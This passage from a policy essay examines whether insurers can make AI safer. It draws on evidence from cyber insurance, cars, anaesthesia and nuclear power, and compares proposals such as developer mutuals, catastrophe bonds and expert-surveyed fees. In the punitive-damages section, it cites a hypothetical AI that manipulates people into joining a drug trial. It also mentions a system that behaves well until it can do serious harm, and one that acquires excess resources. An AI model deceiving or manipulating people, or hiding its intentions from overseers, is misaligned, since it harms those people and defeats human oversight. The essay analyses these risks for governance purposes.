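Even a steady loss ratio would not show that insurers reward security. Suppose half of an insurer's 1,000 customers use multi-factor authentication and have expected claims of $5,000 a year, while the other half have expected claims of $15,000. If every customer pays a $20,000 annual premium, the loss ratio is 50%. If the insurer instead charges the first group $10,000 and the second $30,000, the loss ratio is still 50%. Adopting multi-factor authentication saves a company $20,000 a year under the second set of prices but nothing under the first. Trout accepts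 this limit and says the whole line's profits show little about how accurately insurers price each customer.

The recovery after 2021 also came mostly from higher prices. The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, gives premiums and policy counts that imply an average premium for American insurers of about $690 in 2020, $1,290 in 2021 and $1,860 in 2022. Applying the loss ratios to these premiums gives claims of about $850 per policy in 2021 and between $800 and $890 in 2022. By this rough measure, insurers' margins improved a great deal while the average customer's losses barely changed.

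More recent figures fit Trout's account of cyber insurance as a profitable line, but also suggest that competition is reducing its profits. Hinton's *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (2026) reports that claims rose by 20% in 2025 and the number of policies by 33%. Claims per policy therefore fell by about a tenth, although many of the new policies may be small. The loss ratio still rose, and in early 2026 prices fell for the eighth quarter in a row. An AM Best analyst quoted by Reinsurance News contrasts these price cuts with the ransomware surge, when insurers raised prices immediately. The loss ratio may rise further. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that claims by third parties, which usually take longer to settle, are growing by 30%.

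### Did required controls work?

Insurers can demand a safeguard without knowing exactly what it is worth. Trout reports that cyber insurers now agree on requiring certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication and software that watches individual computers for attacks. Many also scan their customers' systems throughout the year, and cloud companies give them data that customers used to report themselves. These scans and data partly address the complaint about questionnaires. An outside scan can find an unpatched server, but the insurer may miss an old account that lacks multi-factor authentication unless the cloud provider shares its settings.

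The number of attacks these requirements prevented is much harder to estimate. AM Best credited the better results of 2022 to higher prices, stricter underwriting and a fall in ransomware attacks, all in the same year. Attacks may have fallen partly because companies had better controls, but the war in Ukraine also disrupted criminal gangs in the region. A convincing study would compare similar companies that had to adopt a control at different times, for instance because their policies renewed in different months.

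The requirements also came late. Trout and colleagues argue that if reinsurers had insisted on minimum controls earlier, underwriters might have got more customers to use multi-factor authentication in time to limit the surge in ransomware. When prices are falling, an underwriter who demands better security can easily lose the customer. If that is right, cyber insurers had the most influence over security just after their worst losses, and have been losing it since.

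Cyber insurers have limited influence in any case because they cover so little. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance pays for 1% to 10% of all cyber losses, and for 28% of the loss in an average breach at an insured company.

### Cars and fuel tanks

Some of the best evidence on insurance and safety comes from cars, because accidents are common and states changed their laws at different times. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared American states from 1970 to 1998, when many made car insurance compulsory. They used these legal changes to separate the effect of insurance from other differences between states. They estimated that road deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage point drop in the share of uninsured drivers.

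The direction of the effect fits the theory of moral hazard, but the size is hard to believe. If the 1% of drivers who became insured had previously caused 1% of deaths, they would have to cause three times as many once insured. Uninsured drivers are probably more dangerous than average, and some may drive more after buying insurance. Even so, the estimate may reflect something else that changed when states passed these laws. Cohen and Dehejia also found about 6% more deaths under no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for accidents. Trout reports that the wider research on no-fault laws is inconclusive.

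Insurers can do more to improve safety when they observe how people drive. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied an American insurer that offered drivers a possible discount if they let it track their driving for a time. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, which would make the scheme look effective even if nobody drove differently. But they also found that drivers became about 30% safer while the insurer was tracking them. The insurer seems to have caused this improvement, at least among people willing to be watched.

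Petrol stations provide similar evidence. Their underground tanks can leak and pollute drinking water, and owners must show that they could pay for a clean-up. Some American states ran funds that covered every owner on much the same terms, whatever the condition of the tanks. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) used 14 years of records on individual stations to study what happened when a state ended its fund and owners had to buy private insurance. Leaks fell by more than 20%. Private insurers charged more for leak-prone tanks, which gave owners a reason to close or replace them. This is good evidence that pricing by risk is safer than a flat price, but not that private insurance is safer than no insurance, because the study compared two kinds of cover.

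Insurers also influence car design through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which they fund to crash-test and rate new models. In a rollover, people in cars from 2010–2016 are 27% less likely to die or be seriously injured than people in cars from 1995–1999. Trout and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to design changes that the ratings prompted. It is plausible that ratings affect design, since carmakers advertise good ones. But during the same period the government strengthened its standard for car roofs and side airbags became more common, which may also explain some of the improvement.

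### Anaesthesia and factory work

People who think insurers can make AI safer often cite anaesthesia. American anaesthetists faced rising malpractice premiums in the 1970s. Their professional society later persuaded insurers to open the files of closed malpractice claims, and its reviewers looked for patterns in how patients were harmed. Trout and colleagues report that anaesthetists who adopted the resulting practices received premium discounts of 15% to 25%. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s.

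Insurers probably deserve only part of the credit. The comparison starts years before the project, known as Closed Claims, began in the mid-1980s. In the same decade, hospitals began using devices that continuously measure the oxygen in a patient's blood, and they might have bought these anyway. The size of the improvement is also disputed. Robert Lagasse, an anaesthetist, reviewed the evidence in 2002 and put the death rate at about 1 in 13,000, with little change over the previous decade.

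Trout and colleagues also note that death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 32% in the 1990s. That could happen without any improvement in safety. If 56 of 100 claims are for death or permanent brain damage, and patients start bringing 75 more claims for minor injuries, the share drops to 32% even though the same number of people were severely harmed. Claims files don't record how many operations went well, so they are better for finding causes of harm than for measuring how often it happens.

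Closed Claims is still a useful model for AI insurers because insurers let outside experts study the failures behind their claims, and the experts published what they learned, which is the opposite of what the cyber lawyers do.

Workers' compensation is a larger but less clear case. From the 1910s, American states made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945, a result Trout calls remarkable. But most states had passed their laws well before 1926, and over those two decades factories also replaced much of their machinery, unions grew, and the Depression closed many plants.

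Studies that compare states before and after they adopted workers' compensation give mixed results. James Chelius found in the 1970s that deaths from machinery fell, while Price Fishback found in 1987 that deaths in coal mines rose. One explanation is that safety was easier to check in factories, where an inspector could see whether a machine had a guard. Miners worked in scattered underground rooms where it was expensive to supervise them, so mine owners often found it cheaper to pay for accidents than to prevent them.

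### Reactors and electrical goods

Nuclear insurers inspect plants closely. American Nuclear Insurers, which sells liability cover for reactors, employs nuclear engineers and adds a surcharge to a plant's premium if its inspectors find problems. According to Trout, these surcharges correlate with the government regulator's reports and with a safety index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute usually keeps its index private, so the insurer's inspectors were probably not just copying it. The inspectors could evidently tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, whereas most cyber insurers cannot make that distinction among their customers.

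It is unclear whether the surcharges made plants safer. Trout says serious incidents have fallen by more than a factor of ten, "in no small part thanks to insurers". But after Three Mile Island the regulator also tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and everyone in the industry knew another accident could end it. The power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and accredits their training. They also own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, that gives discounts for good results. The discounts probably helped keep managers' attention on the inspections, but nobody can compare these plants with similar uninsured ones.

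Fire insurers in the United States founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because electricity was starting fires. The laboratory tested wires and appliances and labelled those that passed, so an insurer or builder could check the label instead of testing the product. There is no good estimate of how many fires this prevented, since wiring, building codes and fire brigades all improved over the same years. Testing a product once did cost much less than having every insurer test it for every customer, and AI insurers face the same problem. Unlike a lamp, though, an AI model can change after it passes a test, because its developer can update it.

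### How often do insurers act like regulators?

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can often control risk as well as a government regulator, or better. Insurers learn from claims, inspect customers, set conditions and refuse to pay if customers break them. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps the money it would have paid on every claim it prevents before renewal. Safer customers also let it offer lower prices and win business.

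Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers usually have weak reasons to make their customers safer. Suppose an insurer spends $10,000 on a safety visit that prevents $6,000 of claims a year. It loses $4,000 in the first year and comes out ahead in the second, but only if the customer stays and keeps paying the old price. A competitor that spent nothing on the visit can offer the now safer customer a lower premium. The customer may also decide it needs less insurance.

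Both sides agree that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but disagree about how often. Lists of examples can't settle this, because each side can choose its own. The studies of drivers and fuel tanks are more informative. They support Ben-Shahar and Logue in cases where the insurer can observe the risk and charge for it. Abraham and Schwarcz's argument explains cyber insurance better, because many cyber insurers compete for customers whose security they can't easily observe.

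Their argument about competitors is weaker when one insurer insures a whole industry, as American Nuclear Insurers does for some kinds of cover, or when the customers own the insurer. Trout cites evidence from Swiss housing insurance that monopoly insurers spend more on preventing losses. He also warns that courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so a monopoly insurer could keep claims down by keeping standards low across the industry.

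### Which conditions AI insurance meets in 2026

The cases suggest five conditions that make it more likely that insurers will reduce harm.

| Condition | Where insurers had it | AI insurance in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers can see how careful a customer is | Reactors, tracked drivers | Possible, but uncommon |
| Safeguards keep working for years | Oxygen monitors, machine guards | For a few safeguards |
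| Insurers share what they learn, or one covers most of the market | Anaesthesia, reactors | No |
| Whoever causes the harm reliably pays | Workers' compensation, fuel tanks | For some harms |
| Customers must stay insured | Reactors, fuel tanks | No |

AI insurers could meet the first condition more easily than cyber insurers. They can test a chatbot cheaply, and an agent's traces record its actions in more detail than a car's tracking device records a driver's. Few insurers have used these advantages so far. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but underwriters who tested their customers' systems would not have to guess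 how well the risk was managed.

People in the industry told Trout that insurers also tend to pay far more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million than to smaller ones. The specialist AI policies on sale have limits of up to $25 million or $50 million, so an insurer may find it worthwhile to run automatic tests on these customers but not to send engineers.

AI has fewer lasting safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on how to make it safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and red teaming, but this is too pessimistic about agents used by businesses. A hard cap on refunds or a backup of the production database will work whichever model the agent runs on, much as a machine guard works whoever operates the machine. Safeguards inside the model are more like ransomware defences, which insurers have to revise as attackers adapt.

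AI insurers have no shared claims database. Large cyber insurers didn't form theirs, CyberAcuView, until 2021, long after the cyber insurance market began. Trout and colleagues argue that AI insurers have less to lose by sharing than cyber insurers do, because a model's error rate contains no personal data and is out of date within months. A start-up that sells its knowledge of AI failures may still prefer to keep its records private.

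Liability is clearest when AI physically injures someone and weakest when a business loses money and its contract caps what the developer owes. Insurers are therefore likely to push harder for safer delivery robots than for more accurate business chatbots.

No general law requires AI companies to carry liability insurance, so a company that dislikes an inspection can go without cover. Insurers can also refuse to cover AI risks, using exclusions like those CSIS describes. A company that loses its cover may abandon a risky use of AI, which would reduce harm. If it continues uninsured, its insurer no longer has a reason to inspect the system or ask for a backup.

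## Who would pay for catastrophes too large for private insurers?

Insurers call an event a catastrophe when losses reach a few hundred million dollars, which is small compared with the disasters some AI researchers fear. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could pay, with some strain, for AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions, but expect little private cover beyond that. They give no calculation for this threshold, but it fits what happened after the September 2001 attacks, when insurers paid $32.5 billion and many then stopped covering terrorism. Losses from the collapse of critical infrastructure or an attack with a biological weapon could reach hundreds of billions.

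Insurers are willing to sell much less coverage than they could pay out. After talking to insurers, Trout estimated that one AI developer might be able to buy a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe coverage, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. He expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million.

### Damages beyond what a company can pay

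Suppose an AI developer could pay at most $20 billion in damages, from its assets and insurance together. Each year it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that costs other people $200 billion, so the expected harm is $200 million a year. Like the judgment-proof start-up in the earlier example, the developer has too little reason to prevent the accident. A safeguard that halves the chance of it prevents $100 million of expected harm a year but saves the developer only $10 million. A system for quickly shutting down every copy of the model might prevent just as much expected harm by halving the damage, but it would save the developer nothing, because the accident would still bankrupt it.

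In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil concludes that liability for actual harm cannot control risks this large. After the worst disasters, there might be no working court in which to sue.

### When terrorism cover disappeared

A lack of insurance can also worsen the economic damage after a catastrophe. Many American bank loans required borrowers to have insurance that they could no longer buy after September 11. Trout and colleagues report that this grounded airlines and halted large construction projects until the government stepped in. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the government agreed to pay part of insurers' losses from future attacks. Britain had set up a similar scheme, Pool Re, in 1993, after IRA bombs drove reinsurers out of the market.

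In today's money, Trout and colleagues put the loss of life in the September 11 attacks at $14 billion, the loss of property at $42 billion, and the total including lost output at about $150 billion. The total was about 2.7 times the direct loss, and they attribute most of the total to public fear. They warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output. At the 2001 ratio, the total loss would be about $270 billion. The ratio could well be higher for an AI disaster, because American growth and share prices now depend heavily on AI investment. But the estimate of several trillion dollars comes from cyberattack scenarios and implies a knock-on effect roughly ten times as strong as in 2001.

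The American programme brought terrorism cover back, but insurers pay the government nothing in advance for its guarantee. Trout and colleagues call the guarantee a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has led to moral hazard.

### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

Trout and colleagues' preferred precedent is nuclear power. American electricity companies largely refused to build reactors until the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped their liability and arranged insurance to cover it. The scheme now has three layers.

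| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | About $500 million |
| Second | All reactor owners, after an accident | About $13 billion |
| Third | The federal government | Whatever Congress decides |

The second layer is probably larger by now. Since 2023, owners have been liable for up to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion for some 95 reactors.

If an accident caused $5 billion of damage, private insurers would pay the first $500 million and the owners would split the other $4.5 billion, paying about $47 million per reactor. The owner of the damaged reactor would pay the same share as the others and would also lose the reactor. This layer does little to reward a careful owner, but it gives every owner a reason to monitor the others.

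The government once guaranteed part of the damages itself and charged reactor owners a fee equal to the reactor's maximum power multiplied by a fixed rate. At $30 per megawatt of heat, the owner of a 3,000-megawatt reactor paid $90,000 a year, however well the staff ran it. Trout (2024), writing before he joined AIUC, points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that such a fee could influence only the choice of reactor size. Careful operation affects the price only in the first layer, where the insurer's inspectors can add a surcharge.

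The scheme has earned the government a modest profit, but no American accident has been large enough to get past the first layer, so the profit does not show that the fees were high enough. After inflation, private insurers offer little more cover per site than they did in 1957, although the business has been profitable. A government backstop for AI might therefore last much longer than its supporters intend.

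CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar scheme for AI, in which about $500 million of private insurance and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars would pay before the government does. It also wants the law to define in advance which failures count, how large the losses must be, and who certifies the event. Otherwise insurers and victims could fight over whether the government has to pay, and spend years in court as Merck and its insurers did after NotPetya.

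### Five proposals for AI

A mutual is an insurer that its policyholders own. A catastrophe bond is an investment whose buyers lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Punitive damages are a penalty that courts add to ordinary compensation.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who sets the price | Would a safer developer pay less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual of AI developers | The developers together | The mutual | If members agree to charge one another different rates |
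| Compulsory cover from an outside insurer | The insurer, from developers' premiums | The insurer | If the insurer can tell who is safer |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, in return for yearly payments | Investors, using a safety index | If the index is accurate |
| Government programme | The government, which collects fees | A survey of experts | If the survey asks about each developer |
| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer responsible | Courts | If safer developers have fewer near misses |

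### Compulsory cover and mutuals

Trout would require only the few most advanced developers to buy cover, with limits of about $2 billion or more. The policies would have to cover attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons and similar dangers that insurers usually exclude. He would also bar pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because a developer could use one to satisfy the law without any outsider judging its risks.

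At 6% of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost the invented developer $120 million a year. If the insurer halved the premium in return for the safeguard that halves the chance of an accident, the developer would save $60 million, compared with $10 million under liability alone. It would still save nothing by installing the shutdown system, because $100 billion of damage is far above the limit. Trout thinks limits do little harm if they are high enough, since companies probably stop adding safeguards beyond a certain level of possible damage. This guess is least convincing for safeguards that limit the size of a disaster.

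Insurers might not sell such policies voluntarily, so Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual. If developers refused, the state could make insurers provide the cover jointly, at a higher price. A mutual returns surpluses to its members and could borrow their engineers to assess risks. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and their AIUC colleague Rune Kvist add that a mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for research.

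The law could also push developers towards a mutual insurer by making them pay whatever damages a bankrupt competitor still owed, a proposal known as shared residual liability (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Each developer would then have a reason to monitor its competitors, and together they might insure themselves, as many of the largest American law firms do.

A mutual of five or six developers would spread losses much less widely than one covering 95 reactors. A serious AI accident could also lower every member's share price just when the mutual asked them for money. The mutual would need to collect most of its funds beforehand or buy reinsurance from outside the industry.

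The mutual could also keep out competitors. A start-up that had to join before training a large model would need permission from its established rivals, who could set standards that only large companies can afford. Trout suggests lower required limits for smaller developers. He also argues that barring captives helps start-ups, because the largest companies would otherwise insure themselves and leave too few customers for an outside market. Both points concern the price and availability of insurance, so a regulator would still need to hear appeals from companies that the mutual turned away.

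### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising money for these catastrophes from investors. They would pay into a separate company that holds the money in safe assets, and the AI developer would pay them a yearly sum, much like a premium. If a defined AI catastrophe happened, some or all of the investors' money would go towards the damage. Developers with better scores on an independent safety index would pay less each year.

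The article assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want another four to six times that amount for taking such an uncertain risk. Developers would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, investors could provide between $350 million and $500 million in cover. The article projects that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but $5 billion would cover only 2.5% of the damage in the $200 billion accident.

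The incentive for safety would also be weak at first. A developer with $80 million of cover would save $3.2 million a year if its premium rate fell from 14% to 10%. According to the same article, leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance.

The bond contract must define what counts as a catastrophe. If investors pay only after a court awards damages, victims may wait for years. Tying payment to a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would release the money quickly, but the payout might not match the harm. The bond could also pay when losses across the whole industry pass a threshold, which avoids disputes about fault but weakens each developer's incentive to prevent failures.

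AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, it would be a sign that the risk is higher than developers assume. It could equally mean that investors did not understand the bonds. Trout and colleagues note that investors know far less about the risk than developers do, and that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Investors would probably lose money on technology shares at the same time as on the bonds, so they may demand a higher return than they do on earthquake bonds.

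### Asking experts to set a government fee

In Trout's 2024 proposal, the government would promise to pay for AI disasters in exchange for fees from developers. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join and pay for each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and respondents to a yearly survey would estimate its probability. Most would be independent experts, but developers would have to take part too because they know the most about their own systems.

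Nobody can wait for a disaster to see which experts were right, so Trout uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the economist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that turn out more common than the group predicted.

Suppose experts are asked whether a model of a given size has more than a 1% chance of causing a certain disaster within five years. On average, they predict that 20% of the group will say yes, but 30% do. A "yes" then earns ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 points, and a "no" earns ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13.

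This rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high expects more people to agree than the average prediction suggests, and so expects "yes" to pay best. The reasoning holds only if most other respondents are honest. Honest answers can still be wrong. If every expert overlooks the same danger, the fee will be too low.

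Developers have a reason to understate the risk. If a lower estimate would cut the hypothetical developer's fee from $200 million to $100 million, a small payment for honesty would not persuade it to report the risk accurately. Trout suggests much larger payments, or leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. The developer would then gain nothing directly by understating the risk, but it could raise its competitors' fees by exaggerating, so the payments for honesty would have to outweigh that incentive too.

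Developers could also collude to give low answers. Trout would fine them for this, reward whistleblowers, and survey mostly people who have no stake in the result. He would also forbid participants to run their own polls of experts just beforehand, because the method relies on predictions that come from private knowledge. It might be hard to find enough independent experts, since many people who understand these systems work for developers or hope to.

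The fee may also repeat the fault that Trout finds in nuclear fees. He recommends tying it to the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, and his sample survey question covers any AI trained with a given amount. A careful developer and a careless one would then pay the same fee for models trained with the same adjusted amount of computation. Safeguards would lower a developer's fee only if the survey also covered each company's safeguards.

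Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with many supporters. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers each gave $1 million, the project would get $25 million, including $20 million from the government. If a single developer gave $5 million, the government would add nothing. A developer could cheat by splitting its contribution among partners who pretend to be independent.

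### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes that courts hold developers of advanced AI systems strictly liable, and award punitive damages when a small accident shows that the developer risked a much larger one. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer serious side effects. The developer would pay for their injuries and for the risk that a similar system might deceive people on a far larger scale.

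Suppose the invented developer can expect ten such near misses for every catastrophe. The chance of a near miss is then 1 in 100 a year. To make the developer bear the full $200 million of yearly expected harm, a court would have to award $20 billion for each near miss, which is the most the developer can pay. With 100 near misses per catastrophe, $2 billion each would be enough. With only two, each award would have to be $100 billion, so the developer would again escape most of the cost.

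Weil accepts this limit and says that governments may need to approve models before release if warnings are likely to be rare. Warnings may be rarest for the systems he worries about most, since a system that behaves well until it can do serious harm gives none.

Trout objects that courts would have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen, and that their estimates would vary widely. Very large punitive awards might also violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process, and developers might decide to spend money on good lawyers rather than on safety. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, so the proposal needs a duty to report them.

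*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) also covers events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe. But Trout would cap the developer's liability, as the Price-Anderson Act does, and require the developer to insure up to the cap. Weil rejects such caps for AI, arguing that they make sense for compensating victims but not for preventing disasters. Insurers would find capped liability easier to price.

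### Bailouts and false reassurance

Trout and colleagues argue that no government can credibly refuse to help after a disaster, so developers already have a free guarantee. With a formal scheme, the government could at least charge for it and demand better security in return. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of dangerous capabilities.

CSIS says a backstop would cost nothing if private insurers managed without it. But even if taxpayers paid no claims, a cheap guarantee can encourage risky behaviour. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, also questions whether public money should support private AI risks when the technology, unlike vaccines, does not clearly provide a public good. Many victims might live in other countries, and a government running a national scheme would have to decide whether to cover them.

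Insurance could also make the public feel safer than it is. A developer with a $2 billion policy could truthfully say that it carries catastrophe insurance, although the policy would cover only 1% of a $200 billion accident. Trout accepts that private oversight could weaken the case for building up public regulators, but notes that insurers have sometimes lobbied for stricter rules, as they did with airbags. No scheme can compensate anyone for human extinction, but Trout and colleagues hope that insuring smaller, related disasters will lead to safeguards against it.

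### Laws and bills in 2026

No American law passed in 2026 appears to require AI developers to carry catastrophe insurance. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the advanced AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In Congress, a June draft called the Great American AI Act would require large developers to hire licensed auditors. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, give developers a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. China issued guidelines in March that promote AI insurance and call for a national system of risk reserves to support specialist cover.

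Some campaigners want American law to go further. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer loses money if it judges a developer too generously. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a model bill for states from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from their most advanced models.

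An Illinois bill introduced in February would instead protect developers from civil liability when people use their models to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). If the bill passed, compulsory liability insurance would do little to prevent those disasters.
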